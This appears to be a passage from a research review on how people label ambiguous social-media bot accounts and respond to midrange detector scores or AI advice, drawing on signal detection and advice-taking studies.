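| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Label rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 | 62.5% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| More willing to answer "bot" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 62.5% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Better at telling bots from humans | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 72.5% | 1.23 | 0.23 |

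An experiment that recorded only label rates would show a large effect in the middle row and none in the bottom row, although only the judge in the bottom row has improved.

Suppose every account in an experiment displays a score of exactly fifty percent. The score is the same for bots and humans, so it can't help judges tell them apart. Judges may still use it to estimate how common bots are in the sample, and those who do will move their criterion. Sensitivity will change only if the score affects how judges work, for example by making them read the profile more carefully.

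Both formulas require the true status of each account, which is often hardest to establish for ambiguous accounts. Golzadeh and colleagues excluded 78 accounts from their final dataset because their comments came partly from a person and partly from automatic tools.

Some studies apply the same formulas to whether people accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34 percent of cases when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. Here d′ measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and the value of c indicates a general reluctance to take advice. A fifty percent score is neither correct nor incorrect advice, so this method doesn't apply to it.

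### Following one person's answers

Group comparisons don't reveal who changed their mind. For that, researchers ask each person to judge an account before and after seeing the AI's output. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis (2026) in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this procedure. It makes it possible to calculate the switch rate:

switch rate = answers changed to match the machine / first answers that differed from the machine's

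The switch rate works for the forced-label group but is undefined when people see only a fifty percent score. For the midrange group, researchers can count changes in either direction. They should then subtract the changes made by a no-score group that also answers twice, since people sometimes reconsider without any prompt. Even then, the measure misses a person who answers "bot" both times but goes from 90 to 60 percent sure.

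Asking for probabilities solves this problem, because a person can move towards fifty percent even though no label corresponds to it. The usual measure is the weight on advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give as

weight on advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

where A is the first estimate, R is the machine's recommendation and B is the final estimate. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has this fraction upside down.) A judge who first puts the chance of a bot at 80 percent, sees a score of 50 and settles on 65 has given the score a weight of (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5.

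A score of fifty percent cannot move anyone's estimate across the midpoint if they give the score a weight below 1. A judge who thought an account was more likely a bot than not will still think so after seeing the score. People whose threshold for labeling an account a bot is 0.5 could therefore give the score a weight of 0.9 and never change a label.

When the first estimate is also 50, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers usually drop such answers. *Belief Revision and Delusions* dropped 2.33 percent of answers for this reason and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* dropped 4.64 percent, in experiments that didn't involve bots. The share would probably be larger for bot scores, because "50 percent" is a natural first estimate for an ambiguous account. The dropped answers would also come from the most uncertain people, whose reactions to a midrange score are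 especially relevant.

First estimates close to 50 produce erratic weights. Someone who goes from 52 to 49 gets a weight of 1.5, though the change may be a slip of the hand. Häusser and colleagues lowered all weights above 1 to 1, which affected 8 percent of their data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also leaves out cases where the advice is less than five units from the first estimate. With a bot score of 50, that rule would exclude everyone whose first estimate was from 46 to 54.

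An average weight can also be one that nobody actually gave to the advice. Studies of advice typically report a mean of about 0.3, and Love and colleagues point out that a person could produce this figure by ignoring the advice 70 percent of the time and adopting it fully the other 30 percent. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of weights. An earlier study they cite found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

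Self-rated confidence can change even when the answers stay the same. If people state it as the chance that their label is correct, researchers can compare it with accuracy:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of correct labels

A group that is 75 percent confident on average and labels 60 percent of accounts correctly is overconfident by 15 points. This average can hide larger individual errors, because one person's overconfidence offsets another's underconfidence.

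Many studies measure confidence on a scale such as 1 to 5, which researchers can't subtract from accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues used such a scale and included test questions with fairly obvious answers. In the main experiment, annotators who saw AI suggestions reported more confidence in their answers than unaided annotators did, but the two groups' failure rates on the test questions didn't differ significantly. Those questions checked basic understanding, so they can't show whether the extra confidence was justified on harder excerpts.

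### What counts as appropriate reliance

None of these measures shows whether a person was right to change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches to this question in the 22 studies. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, in which over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which covers only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was correct, but not both. The remaining two took the "dominance" view, which concerns whether the technology's influence helps or harms the final decision.

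The same behaviour can get quite different names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
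| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not classified | detrimental reliance |

The bottom row shows why the appropriateness view arose. A person who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong may have ignored the AI, yet this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view. Studies that take the appropriateness view usually report two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people kept after wrong advice.

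Over-reliance percentages may not be comparable between studies, even when the studies use the same term. The formula in the review's appendix divides the number of right answers that became wrong by the number of initial disagreements. Suppose a person disagrees with a detector 100 times, the detector is wrong in 20 of them, and the person follows it in 10 of those 20. Over-reliance is 10 percent by this formula, although the person accepted half of the wrong advice.

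All three views classify advice as right or wrong, so researchers have to force a fifty percent score, or any other undecided answer, into one of the two categories. One dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalyse comes from an experiment in which people judged 40 political headlines, half of them true, with fact-checks from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer was "unsure" for 65 percent of the true headlines. Like the original researchers, Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which gave ChatGPT an accuracy of 52 percent. It was right on about 80 percent of the headlines for which it gave a verdict. Under this rule, a participant who read that ChatGPT was unsure and then believed a true headline counts as having rejected wrong advice, although ChatGPT had given no verdict.

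Undecided people cause a similar problem. In two other datasets, on deepfake videos and skin cancer, Berger and colleagues randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint of the scale to one side or the other. If they did this separately for each answer, a participant who stayed at the midpoint before and after the advice had a 50% chance of being counted as having switched.

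## Experiments in which people judge ambiguous accounts without a score

To find out how a midrange score affects people's judgements, researchers first need to know how people judge the same accounts without it. The score would hardly matter for an account that people could easily classify by reading a few of its posts. But people find many accounts with midrange scores hard to classify, and their labels depend a good deal on what they expect and whom they disagree with.

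### Accuracy on accounts that scored near the middle

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, used Botometer to find accounts that were hard to judge. From 28,558 followers of members of the US Congress, they drew 785 accounts with scores around 2.5 on Botometer's scale from 0 to 5, and 1,561 with scores below 0.1 or above 4.9. The final pool had 40 profiles. Each participant followed links to 20 live Twitter profiles, half of them bots, and labelled each one "human" or "bot". Participants never saw a score, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

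The team ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In Experiment I, 308 people saw either a set of clear-cut profiles or a set in which half the profiles had scores near 2.5. In Experiment II, 656 people saw the same 20 openly partisan profiles, half of which had ambiguous scores.

Accuracy was lower in both sets that included ambiguous profiles. The paper reports the difference as regression coefficients. On the usual reading, these imply that an average Democrat would correctly label about 78 percent of the profiles in the clear-cut set, 69 percent in the ambiguous set in Experiment I and 72 percent in the partisan set in Experiment II. These figures understate the effect of ambiguity because half the profiles in each harder set were clear-cut. If people in Experiment I did equally well on clear-cut profiles in both groups, they labeled only about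 60 percent of the ambiguous ones correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The correct answer is less certain for an ambiguous account. Two of the authors labeled these profiles as bots or humans using details such as names, pictures, follower counts and the variety of the tweets. They agreed on every profile, and the majority answer of a politically balanced group of participants supported their labels. But both checks rely on people looking at the same public profiles. If a bot fooled the authors, it went into the experiment as a human, and a participant who correctly identified it as a bot lost a point. The perfect agreement suggests that the authors picked profiles that a trained coder could classify. A random account with a score of 2.5 may well be harder to judge.

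Yan and colleagues had already published results from an experiment with 656 people in *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020). Experiment II also had 656 participants and used partisan profiles, so the two papers probably share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The earlier paper reports that participants found conservative profiles more confusing and Republicans did worse at the task than Democrats.

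### What people think of their own ability

Yan and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with three statements about their ability to recognise bots, such as "I will recognize social bots if I encounter them". The average fell from 4.8 before the task to 4.2 after it.

The figures combine all the groups, including the one that saw only clear-cut profiles, so they do not show whether ambiguous accounts make people doubt themselves. There was also no control group that answered the questions twice without labelling any accounts, so some of the drop may come from repeating the questions, as the authors acknowledge.

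Self-rated confidence was a poor guide to skill. Each extra point of confidence before the task was associated with about one more percentage point of accuracy, and confidence explained less than 1 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. Confidence after the task was not significantly related to accuracy. People whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse than the others.

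Participants also came to believe that bots were more common. Before the task they thought that 32 percent of social media accounts were bots, about twice the upper end of the 2017 estimate of 9 to 15 percent for Twitter. After the task they thought it was 38 percent. This belief serves as a person's base rate when they judge an account. In the earlier example, an impression with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raised a judge's estimate from 15 percent to 21 percent. The same impression takes someone who starts at 32 percent to 41 percent, and someone who starts at 38 percent to 48 percent, which is close to fifty-fifty before a detector has scored the account.

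### How far annotators agree

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), the source of the 9 to 15 percent estimate, also has some of the best evidence on whether people agree about accounts across the whole range of scores. The team scored about 14 million active English-language accounts with an early version of the detector that became Botometer. They then drew 300 accounts at random from each tenth of the scale, so midrange accounts were as common in the sample as any others. With the help of four volunteers, they labelled all 3,000 as human, bot or undecided. The annotators saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise rules.

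At least a tenth of the accounts went to more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75 percent of these accounts, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.41. When the team counted scores above 0.5 as "bot", annotators agreed with the detector slightly more often than with each other, 79 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.5.

Varol and colleagues describe how agreement varied with the score but give no figures for individual tenths of the scale. Agreement was higher for scores below 0.4 than for scores above 0.8, and it was low between 0.4 and 0.8, which they call the grey area. The detector's accuracy followed a similar pattern, at above 90 percent for scores below 0.4, above 70 percent for scores above 0.8, and between 60 and 80 percent in the grey area. But the annotators' labels served as the correct answers, so some of the detector's apparent errors in the grey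 area may be the annotators' mistakes.

The 75 percent figure is probably too high for midrange accounts because it averages over easy ones. It also leaves out the most doubtful cases, because the team dropped every account that an annotator had marked "undecided", which may be the most informative answer for a study of midrange scores.

Newer bots also scored near the middle more often. When Varol and colleagues used a detector trained on a mixture of data, scores for bots from an older dataset peaked at about 0.9, and scores for newly labelled bots peaked at about 0.6. They take this as a sign that the newer bots were more sophisticated and behaved more like people.

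### Leaning towards "human"

In Rossi, Mukkamala and colleagues (2022), *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?*, people who couldn't tell what an account was but had to choose between "bot" and "human" mostly answered "human". The experiment showed each of 375 people four profiles from a pool of 18 in an imitation Twitter feed. Each profile had a picture, a name, a handle and one post about the war in Ukraine. Nine profiles belonged to real people, mainly journalists, politicians and other public figures. The other nine were fakes with computer-generated faces and posts by GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old.

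Participants were right 48.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They labelled 18 percent of the fake profiles and about 20 percent of the real ones as bots. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about −0.1, which is effectively no skill, and their response criterion (c) was about 0.9, a strong lean towards "human". Any two participants would have agreed on roughly 70 percent of the profiles because both usually answered "human". That is not far below the 75 percent agreement among Varol's annotators, who did have some skill.

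Participants also rated how likely each account was to be a bot, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 3.19 for fake accounts and 3.26 for real people's accounts, both slightly above the midpoint. On average, then, participants considered a bot about as likely as a human, but they still answered "human" four times out of five.

If participants had answered "human" because they expected few bots, their likelihood ratings should also have been low. The results better fit a threshold above 0.5 for answering "bot", which people would use if they thought a false accusation was worse than a missed bot. The evidence is only suggestive, because a rating of 3 on a five-point scale needn't mean a probability of fifty percent, and an average near 3 can come from many ratings of 1 and 5. Some participants may also have misread the question as asking how sure they were of their label.

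Participants didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing. Afterwards, 83 percent agreed that the task had been easy, although a few wrote comments such as "Once again it is impossible to tell." No part of the profiles showed which ones were fake. The average suspiciousness ratings for the picture, post, name and handle, on a scale from 1 to 10, were all between 4 and about 5 for both real and fake profiles.

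In *Duped by Bots*, Kenny et al. (2022) found that participants judging 50 Twitter personas had modest sensitivity and the same bias toward answering "human". They wrongly conclude in the abstract that people have a "greater aversion to mistaking bots for humans than vice versa", since that aversion would have made participants more ready to answer "bot".

People with more social media experience were worse at telling bots from humans, and those with better analytical reasoning were better at it. The correct answers in this study came from two machine learning models, whose agreement gave each persona a probability of being a bot, so "sensitivity" here means how well people's judgments matched the models' output. This is a particular problem for midrange accounts, because the models' output doesn't clearly classify them as bot or human.

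### When the lean reverses

In a study on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, annotators who judged random accounts tended toward the opposite answer. To know which accounts were bots, Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation*, set up fake groups, paid traders for "likes" on their posts, and recorded which accounts delivered them. Sixty-two students who had attended lectures on bot detection then labeled a mixture of these bots and other accounts as "Bot", "User" or "I do not know".

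The students were correct in about 65 percent of 2,434 answers. This excludes the "I do not know" answers, which made up 15 percent of the original 2,877. As in Varol's study, the accounts that people found most ambiguous had the least influence on the result.

Different groups of students saw the bots alongside different kinds of genuine accounts. The table gives the published rates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

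| Genuine accounts mixed with the bots | Bots called "bot" | Genuine accounts called "bot" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random accounts from the whole network | 65.5% | 61.1% | 0.12 | −0.34 |
| Accounts active in particular groups | 66.5% | 16.1% | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| Accounts of verified students | 70.0% | 7.5% | 1.96 | 0.46 |

The annotators caught about the same share of bots every time, but the share of genuine accounts they mistook for bots varied. Many random VKontakte accounts are empty or inactive, and annotators seem to have treated empty profiles as suspicious. Some of the random accounts may really have been bots, which would inflate the error rate, but a great many would have to be bots to explain a false positive rate of 61 percent.

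The response criterion changed from −0.34 to 0.46, but the annotators may have used the same standard throughout. The criterion measures their cut-off relative to the midpoint between bots and humans, and that midpoint moves when the humans look different. A lean towards "human" in one experiment may therefore partly reflect which humans the researchers chose. Rossi and colleagues chose verified accounts with clear photographs and full names. Midrange scores often go to accounts with very few posts, which people may be much readier to call bots.

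Annotators caught 84 percent of the cheapest bots and 79 percent of the next grade, but only 41 percent of those sold as high quality and 56 percent of those sold as "live". According to the traders, high-quality bots are stolen or bought accounts that once belonged to real users, and "live" bots are real people who do tasks for money. A person may be running either kind by hand, so both kinds may include accounts that are not social bots in the usual sense.

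Kolomeets and colleagues compare the share of bots that annotators labelled "bot" with 50 percent and conclude that people mostly can't detect sophisticated bots. But someone who is guessing may answer "bot" more or less than half the time, and would do so equally often for bots and genuine accounts, so it is better to compare the bots with the genuine accounts. When the genuine accounts belonged to students, annotators labelled 48 percent of high-quality bots and only 7.5 percent of the students "bot", which is far better than guessing. When the genuine accounts were random, they labelled 41 percent of these bots and 61 percent of the genuine accounts "bot", which is worse than guessing.

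### How political disagreement settles doubtful cases

When a profile offers only weak evidence, people's other beliefs, such as the suspicion that political opponents use bots, have more influence on how they label the account. In *Not our kind of crowd!*, Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025) surveyed 452 American Twitter users and found that they tended to associate the dangers of bots with the other side. On a scale from 1 to 5, Democrats rated Republicans' vulnerability to bots at 4.4 and their own party's at 2.8. Republicans rated Democrats' vulnerability at 3.9 and their own party's at 3.3.

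In the same paper's experiment, 619 people judged 12 political profiles, half of them bots. The online appendix to *Not Our Kind of Crowd!* contains regression coefficients from which it is possible to estimate how a typical participant answered:

| Participant | Profile | Bots called "bot" | Humans called "bot" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | pro-Democrat | 21% | 15% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
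| Democrat | pro-Republican | 46% | 33% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Republican | pro-Republican | 33% | 22% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Republican | pro-Democrat | 32% | 26% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Democrats were about twice as likely to call a profile a bot when it supported Republicans, whether it was a bot or a human. Their ability to tell bots from humans hardly changed, but they needed less evidence to answer "bot". Republicans treated profiles from the two parties almost alike. Both groups leaned towards answering "human", though Democrats did so much less when judging Republican profiles.

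These percentages are rough. The appendix lists about 41,000 observations for the bot profiles, but 619 people judging six bots would produce only 3,714, and the difference isn't explained. The very small p-values therefore can't be relied on, and the estimates may also be wrong. The tables don't separate ambiguous profiles from clear ones, so they can't show whether partisan bias is stronger for ambiguous accounts.

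Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect prior beliefs about the parties to matter more when a profile is ambiguous. An uninformative profile has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the judge's estimate. A Democrat who believes that 20 percent of pro-Democrat accounts and 50 percent of pro-Republican accounts are bots will keep those estimates when the profiles are ambiguous. With a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of "bot", the same person would arrive at 83 and 95 percent, and would call both accounts bots. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the beliefs about the two parties, and Democrats and Republicans can't both be right that the other side has a higher share of bots.

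The studies disagree about whether people also judge accounts more accurately when they oppose the accounts' politics. Kenny et al. found greater sensitivity towards personas with opposing political views, perhaps because people look more closely at accounts they dislike. The estimates from Lüders and colleagues show little sign of this. The studies also disagree about which party is more biased. In the 2020 paper on asymmetrical perceptions, the main error was that Republicans mistook conservative bots for humans. In the table, Republicans similarly missed more pro-Republican bots than Democrats did, but Democrats missed even more of the bots on their own side.

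Wischnewski and colleagues, who ran an experiment on perceptions of partisan bots, suggested that people may call an account a bot simply to show disagreement. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of bot accusations on Twitter, objects that they cite only one blog post and a general reference to popular media as support. If some users do this, a detector's score is unlikely to change their labels, because they were not estimating how likely the account was to be automated.

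### Adaptive bots and what several people's reports add

Most of these studies used bots that did not change their behavior to avoid detection. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examined bots that learn to do so. The data come from a five-day experiment on a social network built for research, with accounts for 225 people and 80 bots. Four programs each ran 20 of the bots and promoted opinions on topics such as a wealth tax and genetically modified food. Developers had trained the programs by reinforcement learning, with rewards for winning human followers and shifting opinions, and penalties when an automatic detector suspended one of their bots.

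Of the 225 people, 86 took an active part. At the end of each day, they reported in a survey which accounts they suspected of being bots. They got no feedback, and their performance did not improve significantly over the five days. They could leave out doubtful accounts, unlike participants who must label every account they see.

| Number of reports | Accounts | Bots among them | Share of bots |
|---|---|---|---|
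| 0 | 228 | 38 | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 47% |
| 2 | 19 | 12 | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 86% |

A single report raised the probability that an account was a bot from the base rate of 26 percent to almost exactly 50 percent. This more than doubled the odds, but left about as much uncertainty as a calibrated score of 50 percent. Further reports resolved much of that uncertainty, with each one up to the fourth roughly doubling the odds again, although the figure for four reports rests on only seven accounts.

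Pooling works only for accounts that somebody reports, and nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants may never have come across some of these, so the lack of reports does not show that people judged them all to be human. Each program started with only five active bots and held the other 15 in reserve until the detector suspended active ones, so some of the unreported bots may hardly have posted.

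Giving more weight to reports from people with a good record also makes the reports more useful. La Gatta and colleagues weighted each report by the reporter's F1 score. Compared with flagging every account that had at least one report, this raised the share of flagged accounts that were bots from 57.5 to 67.2 percent, while the share of bots caught fell only from 52.5 to 51.3 percent. The weights were tested on the same experiment they came from, so the gain is probably overstated. A platform would first have to audit its users' reports to learn whose are reliable.

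These percentages also seem to come from a subset of the accounts in which about half were bots. One detector labelled every account a bot and was right 51 percent of the time, which would be impossible across all 305 accounts.

Still, the pooled reports were more accurate than detectors that had never seen these bots. The people's labels were 64.5 percent accurate, compared with 39 to 56 percent for the detectors. People and detectors agreed on which accounts to flag little more often than expected by chance, with kappas between 0 and 0.09. After the researchers retrained the detectors on data from the experiment, the best single detector was 72 percent accurate and a weighted combination of detectors was 78 percent accurate.

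Adding the human reports to that combination raised its accuracy to 79.5 percent. The share of flagged accounts that were bots rose from 83 to 87 percent, and the share of bots caught stayed at 67.5 percent. The paper reports a larger gain for another method, with an F1 score of 0.801, but that figure must be an error. Of the accounts that method flagged, 74.1 percent were bots, and it caught 74.6 percent of all the bots. Those rates give an F1 score of about 0.74, which is no better than the detectors achieved without people.

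## Experiments in which people see a score or machine advice

Experiments on machine advice cover many tasks, from spotting deepfakes to guessing strangers' incomes. Most compare good advice with bad. Cases near fifty percent tend to appear by chance, and the papers often average them with other cases, but readers can still infer something about how people respond to them.

### Deepfake videos that scored exactly fifty percent

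A deepfake detector's probability closely resembles a bot score. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, showed 9,492 people ten-second videos, one at a time, on a public website. Half of the videos were deepfakes, and participants were told this in the instructions. They moved a slider towards "deepfake" or "not a deepfake" to show how confident they were. The slider started in the middle, at "just as likely a DeepFake as not". Participants then saw the probability of a deepfake from the model that had won a competition with $1 million in prizes, and could move the slider again.

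Participants made no change in 76 percent of trials, and they took a median of three seconds to decide. Even so, the model raised the share of correct answers among the 304 paid participants from 66 to 73 percent.

People often followed the model's confident predictions, even when those predictions were wrong. The model gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2 percent chance of being fake, and the share of participants who identified the video correctly fell from 56 to 34 percent after they saw that prediction. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, the model gave an 8 percent chance, and correct answers fell from 70 to 55 percent.

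The main set had 50 videos, and seven scored exactly 0.50. None of the other 43 scores came within three points of that, so 0.50 may have been a default value for videos that the program couldn't analyse properly. Participants saw only the number. The recruited participants' average answer was already on the correct side of the midpoint for six of the seven videos. On average, they put the chance of the correct answer at about 70 percent, so anyone who moved all the way to fifty percent was usually discarding a useful judgement.

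The paper's text groups these seven videos with three that the model misclassified. After people saw the score, their accuracy fell by 2.7 percent on these ten videos and rose by 10.4 percent on the 40 that the model classified correctly. Much of the fall came from one blurry deepfake that the model scored as probably real, on which accuracy fell by 18 percent. If these figures are in the same unit and the videos count equally, accuracy on the other nine fell by only about 1 point on average, and the model misclassified two of those nine as well.

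The scores of fifty percent therefore did little harm, though they may have done some. Groh and colleagues write that wrong or equivocal predictions misled participants in eight of the ten cases. At most three of those eight predictions were wrong, so at least five were scores of fifty percent, and accuracy must have fallen at least slightly on those videos.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference here. Groh and colleagues counted any answer on the right side of the midpoint as correct, and a score of fifty percent rarely moves anyone across the midpoint. The paper plots the changes for "indecisive" predictions separately but doesn't report how many people moved towards the middle.

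### When fifty percent can be the right answer

In an experiment at the University of Osaka, Fu and Hanaki (2024, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*) asked 87 students to read 30 Japanese news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. People had written ten of the articles, and GPT-2, an early language model, had written another ten. The other ten began with human text and ended with text from GPT-2, so an answer of "50" could be literally true. After each estimate, students saw either GPT-4's estimate or another student's and could revise their own.

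Students gave GPT-4's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates a weight of 0.33. With GPT-4's help, their average accuracy (100 minus the error in percentage points) rose from 70 to 73. In further sessions with 133 students in 2025, the weights were 0.51 for GPT-4, 0.55 for linguists and 0.32 for students from the earlier sessions. The linguists' estimates were somewhat less accurate than GPT-4's, though the researchers hadn't paid the linguists for accuracy.

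Fu and Hanaki expected people to rely more on advice about the mixed articles, which seemed harder to judge, but found no such difference. The comparison was based on the articles' actual content, which the students couldn't see. The paper does not compare advice near 50 with advice near 0 or 100, so it can't show whether students discounted midrange numbers.

It was also unclear what those numbers meant. The students estimated a share of the text, but the prompt to GPT-4 asked how real the article was and requested its "belief in its authenticity" from 0 to 100. A reply of 50 could mean that a human had written half of the article, or that the model could not tell who had written it. If it meant the second, students who read it as a share would have mistaken the model's uncertainty for a measurement of the text, like people who read a bot score as the degree of automation.

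The payment rule also gave students a reason to stay near the middle. The researchers picked one estimate at random and paid 2,300 yen minus 0.3 yen times the square of its error in percentage points. An estimate of 50 can't be wrong by more than 50 points, so it guaranteed at least 1,550 yen. Under such a rule, people who move towards fifty percent after seeing a score may be trying to avoid a low payment.

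### Income predictions by confidence band

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 crowdworkers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. The researchers divided a model's confidence in its predictions into five bands, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent, and had each participant judge eight people from each band so that uncertain cases were common. Participants made their own prediction first and then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people.

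The lowest value on this scale is 50 percent. A bot score of 0.1 would be 90 percent confidence in "human", and a bot score of 0.5 would be 50 percent confidence in either label. Half of the participants also saw the model's answer, even when its confidence was close to 50 percent, so their position was much like that of someone who sees "50%: bot". The other half had to decide whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer.

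Participants who didn't see the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence band, so they apparently couldn't tell when the model was unsure. Those who saw the confidence switched much more often when it was above 80 percent. Between 50 and 80 percent the two groups differed little, though below 60 percent those who saw the confidence seemed to trust the model slightly less.

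This is some of the most direct evidence that people discount output near fifty percent, but it is limited. The experiment had nine people in each of eight conditions. The statistical test covers the pattern across all five bands, not the lowest band alone, and the paper shows the rates for each band only in a chart.

Participants would have done slightly better to follow the model even in the lowest band, where its confidence was only 50 to 60 percent. The model was at least a little more accurate than participants in every band, though the gap was small in the lowest one. When a person and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so the model must have been right in more than half of the disagreements in each band.

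Seeing the model's confidence didn't make people's final answers more accurate either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had little to add because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. If most accounts with midrange bot scores also confuse people, telling people to rely on their own judgement about them won't help much.

### A two-stage model of taking advice

In the deepfake experiment, most people ignored the score, but some changed their answers a good deal. This pattern fits the activation-integration model from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). In that model, a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation) and, if so, how much to change their answer (integration).

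More than 1,100 crowdworkers took part in a series of experiments with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Each task had 32 yes-or-no questions. Participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, then saw advice on the same slider and could answer again. Some believed the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people, but both groups saw the same advice. It was an average of about 50 people's answers, which the researchers sometimes shifted in one direction or the other.

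Vodrahalli and colleagues counted a person as activated if the slider moved by at least 3.5 percent of its length. Depending on the task, this happened in 34 to 55 percent of cases when the advice carried the AI label. They then fitted a logistic regression, which with its main terms is

log-odds of activation = baseline + 0.22 × advice confidence − 0.58 × own confidence − 1.56 × agreement + 0.24 × belief in the source

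Agreement is 1 if the advice favours the same answer as the person and 0 otherwise. The other three variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages. "Belief in the source" is how strongly the person thinks an AI would do better than people at the task, or that people would do better than an AI if the advice supposedly came from people.

A person with a 50 percent chance of acting on advice of average confidence would have a 41 percent chance of acting on advice at the exact midpoint of the slider, and a 59 percent chance at either end. These figures assume that advice in the experiment was spread evenly over the slider, which would put the midpoint about 1.7 standard deviations below average confidence. A rise of one standard deviation in the person's own confidence would have a larger effect, lowering the chance from 50 to 36 percent.

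People act on confident advice more often, but the logistic regression model has no cut-off below which they ignore advice. The model assumes a smooth curve, which could hide a sharp change in behaviour near fifty percent, and Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't analyse midrange advice separately. Advice at the exact midpoint favours neither answer, so agreement with it isn't defined.

The minimum movement required to count as activated also makes midrange advice look weaker than it is. Suppose two people both move halfway towards advice of 50 percent. The first goes from 95 to 72.5 and counts as activated, while the second goes from 56 to 53 and counts as having ignored the advice. People who are only slightly suspicious of an account will often be like the second person, because their own estimate is already close to 50 percent.

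For the second stage, the paper reports that the advice's confidence has only a tiny effect on how much people change their judgment. But the outcome in that regression is positive when people become surer of their first answer and negative when they become less sure. Confident advice should raise the outcome when it agrees with the first answer and lower it when it disagrees, and these two effects can cancel out in a single coefficient. The tiny effect therefore doesn't show that people who use advice ignore how confident it is.

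The result for the first stage held up better in further tests. More confident advice also raised activation among participants in the UK and Asia, and among 37 dermatologists who decided from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. The dermatologists saw probabilities from a real, well-calibrated AI and moved the slider in about 30 percent of cases. Those with more experience moved it less often.

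All participants in the main experiments read that the advice was 80 percent accurate. When the researchers told people it was 95 percent accurate, the confidence of individual pieces of advice no longer had a significant effect on activation. Someone who has heard that a bot detector is nearly always right may therefore pay less attention to whether it returned 0.55 or 0.95.

When Fu and Hanaki applied the two-stage model to their own data, they found that students were more likely to use advice that was further from their first estimate, but moved less toward it. The source of the advice influenced both whether students used it and how far they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues had found that the source influenced only whether people used the advice.

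If people underuse modestly confident advice, exaggerating its confidence might help. The same laboratory tested this on hundreds of people in four tasks, and Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) report in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people's final predictions improved when the AI looked more confident than it was. This approach can't help with a score of exactly fifty percent, because that score favors neither answer.

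### How AI answers replaced "I don't know"

In all of these experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Someone who looks up a suspicious account may not have made up their mind, and may not intend to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on whether a machine's answer changes people's willingness to leave a question open.

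Each participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could type an answer, write "I don't know" or leave the space blank. Only some could consult an AI first.

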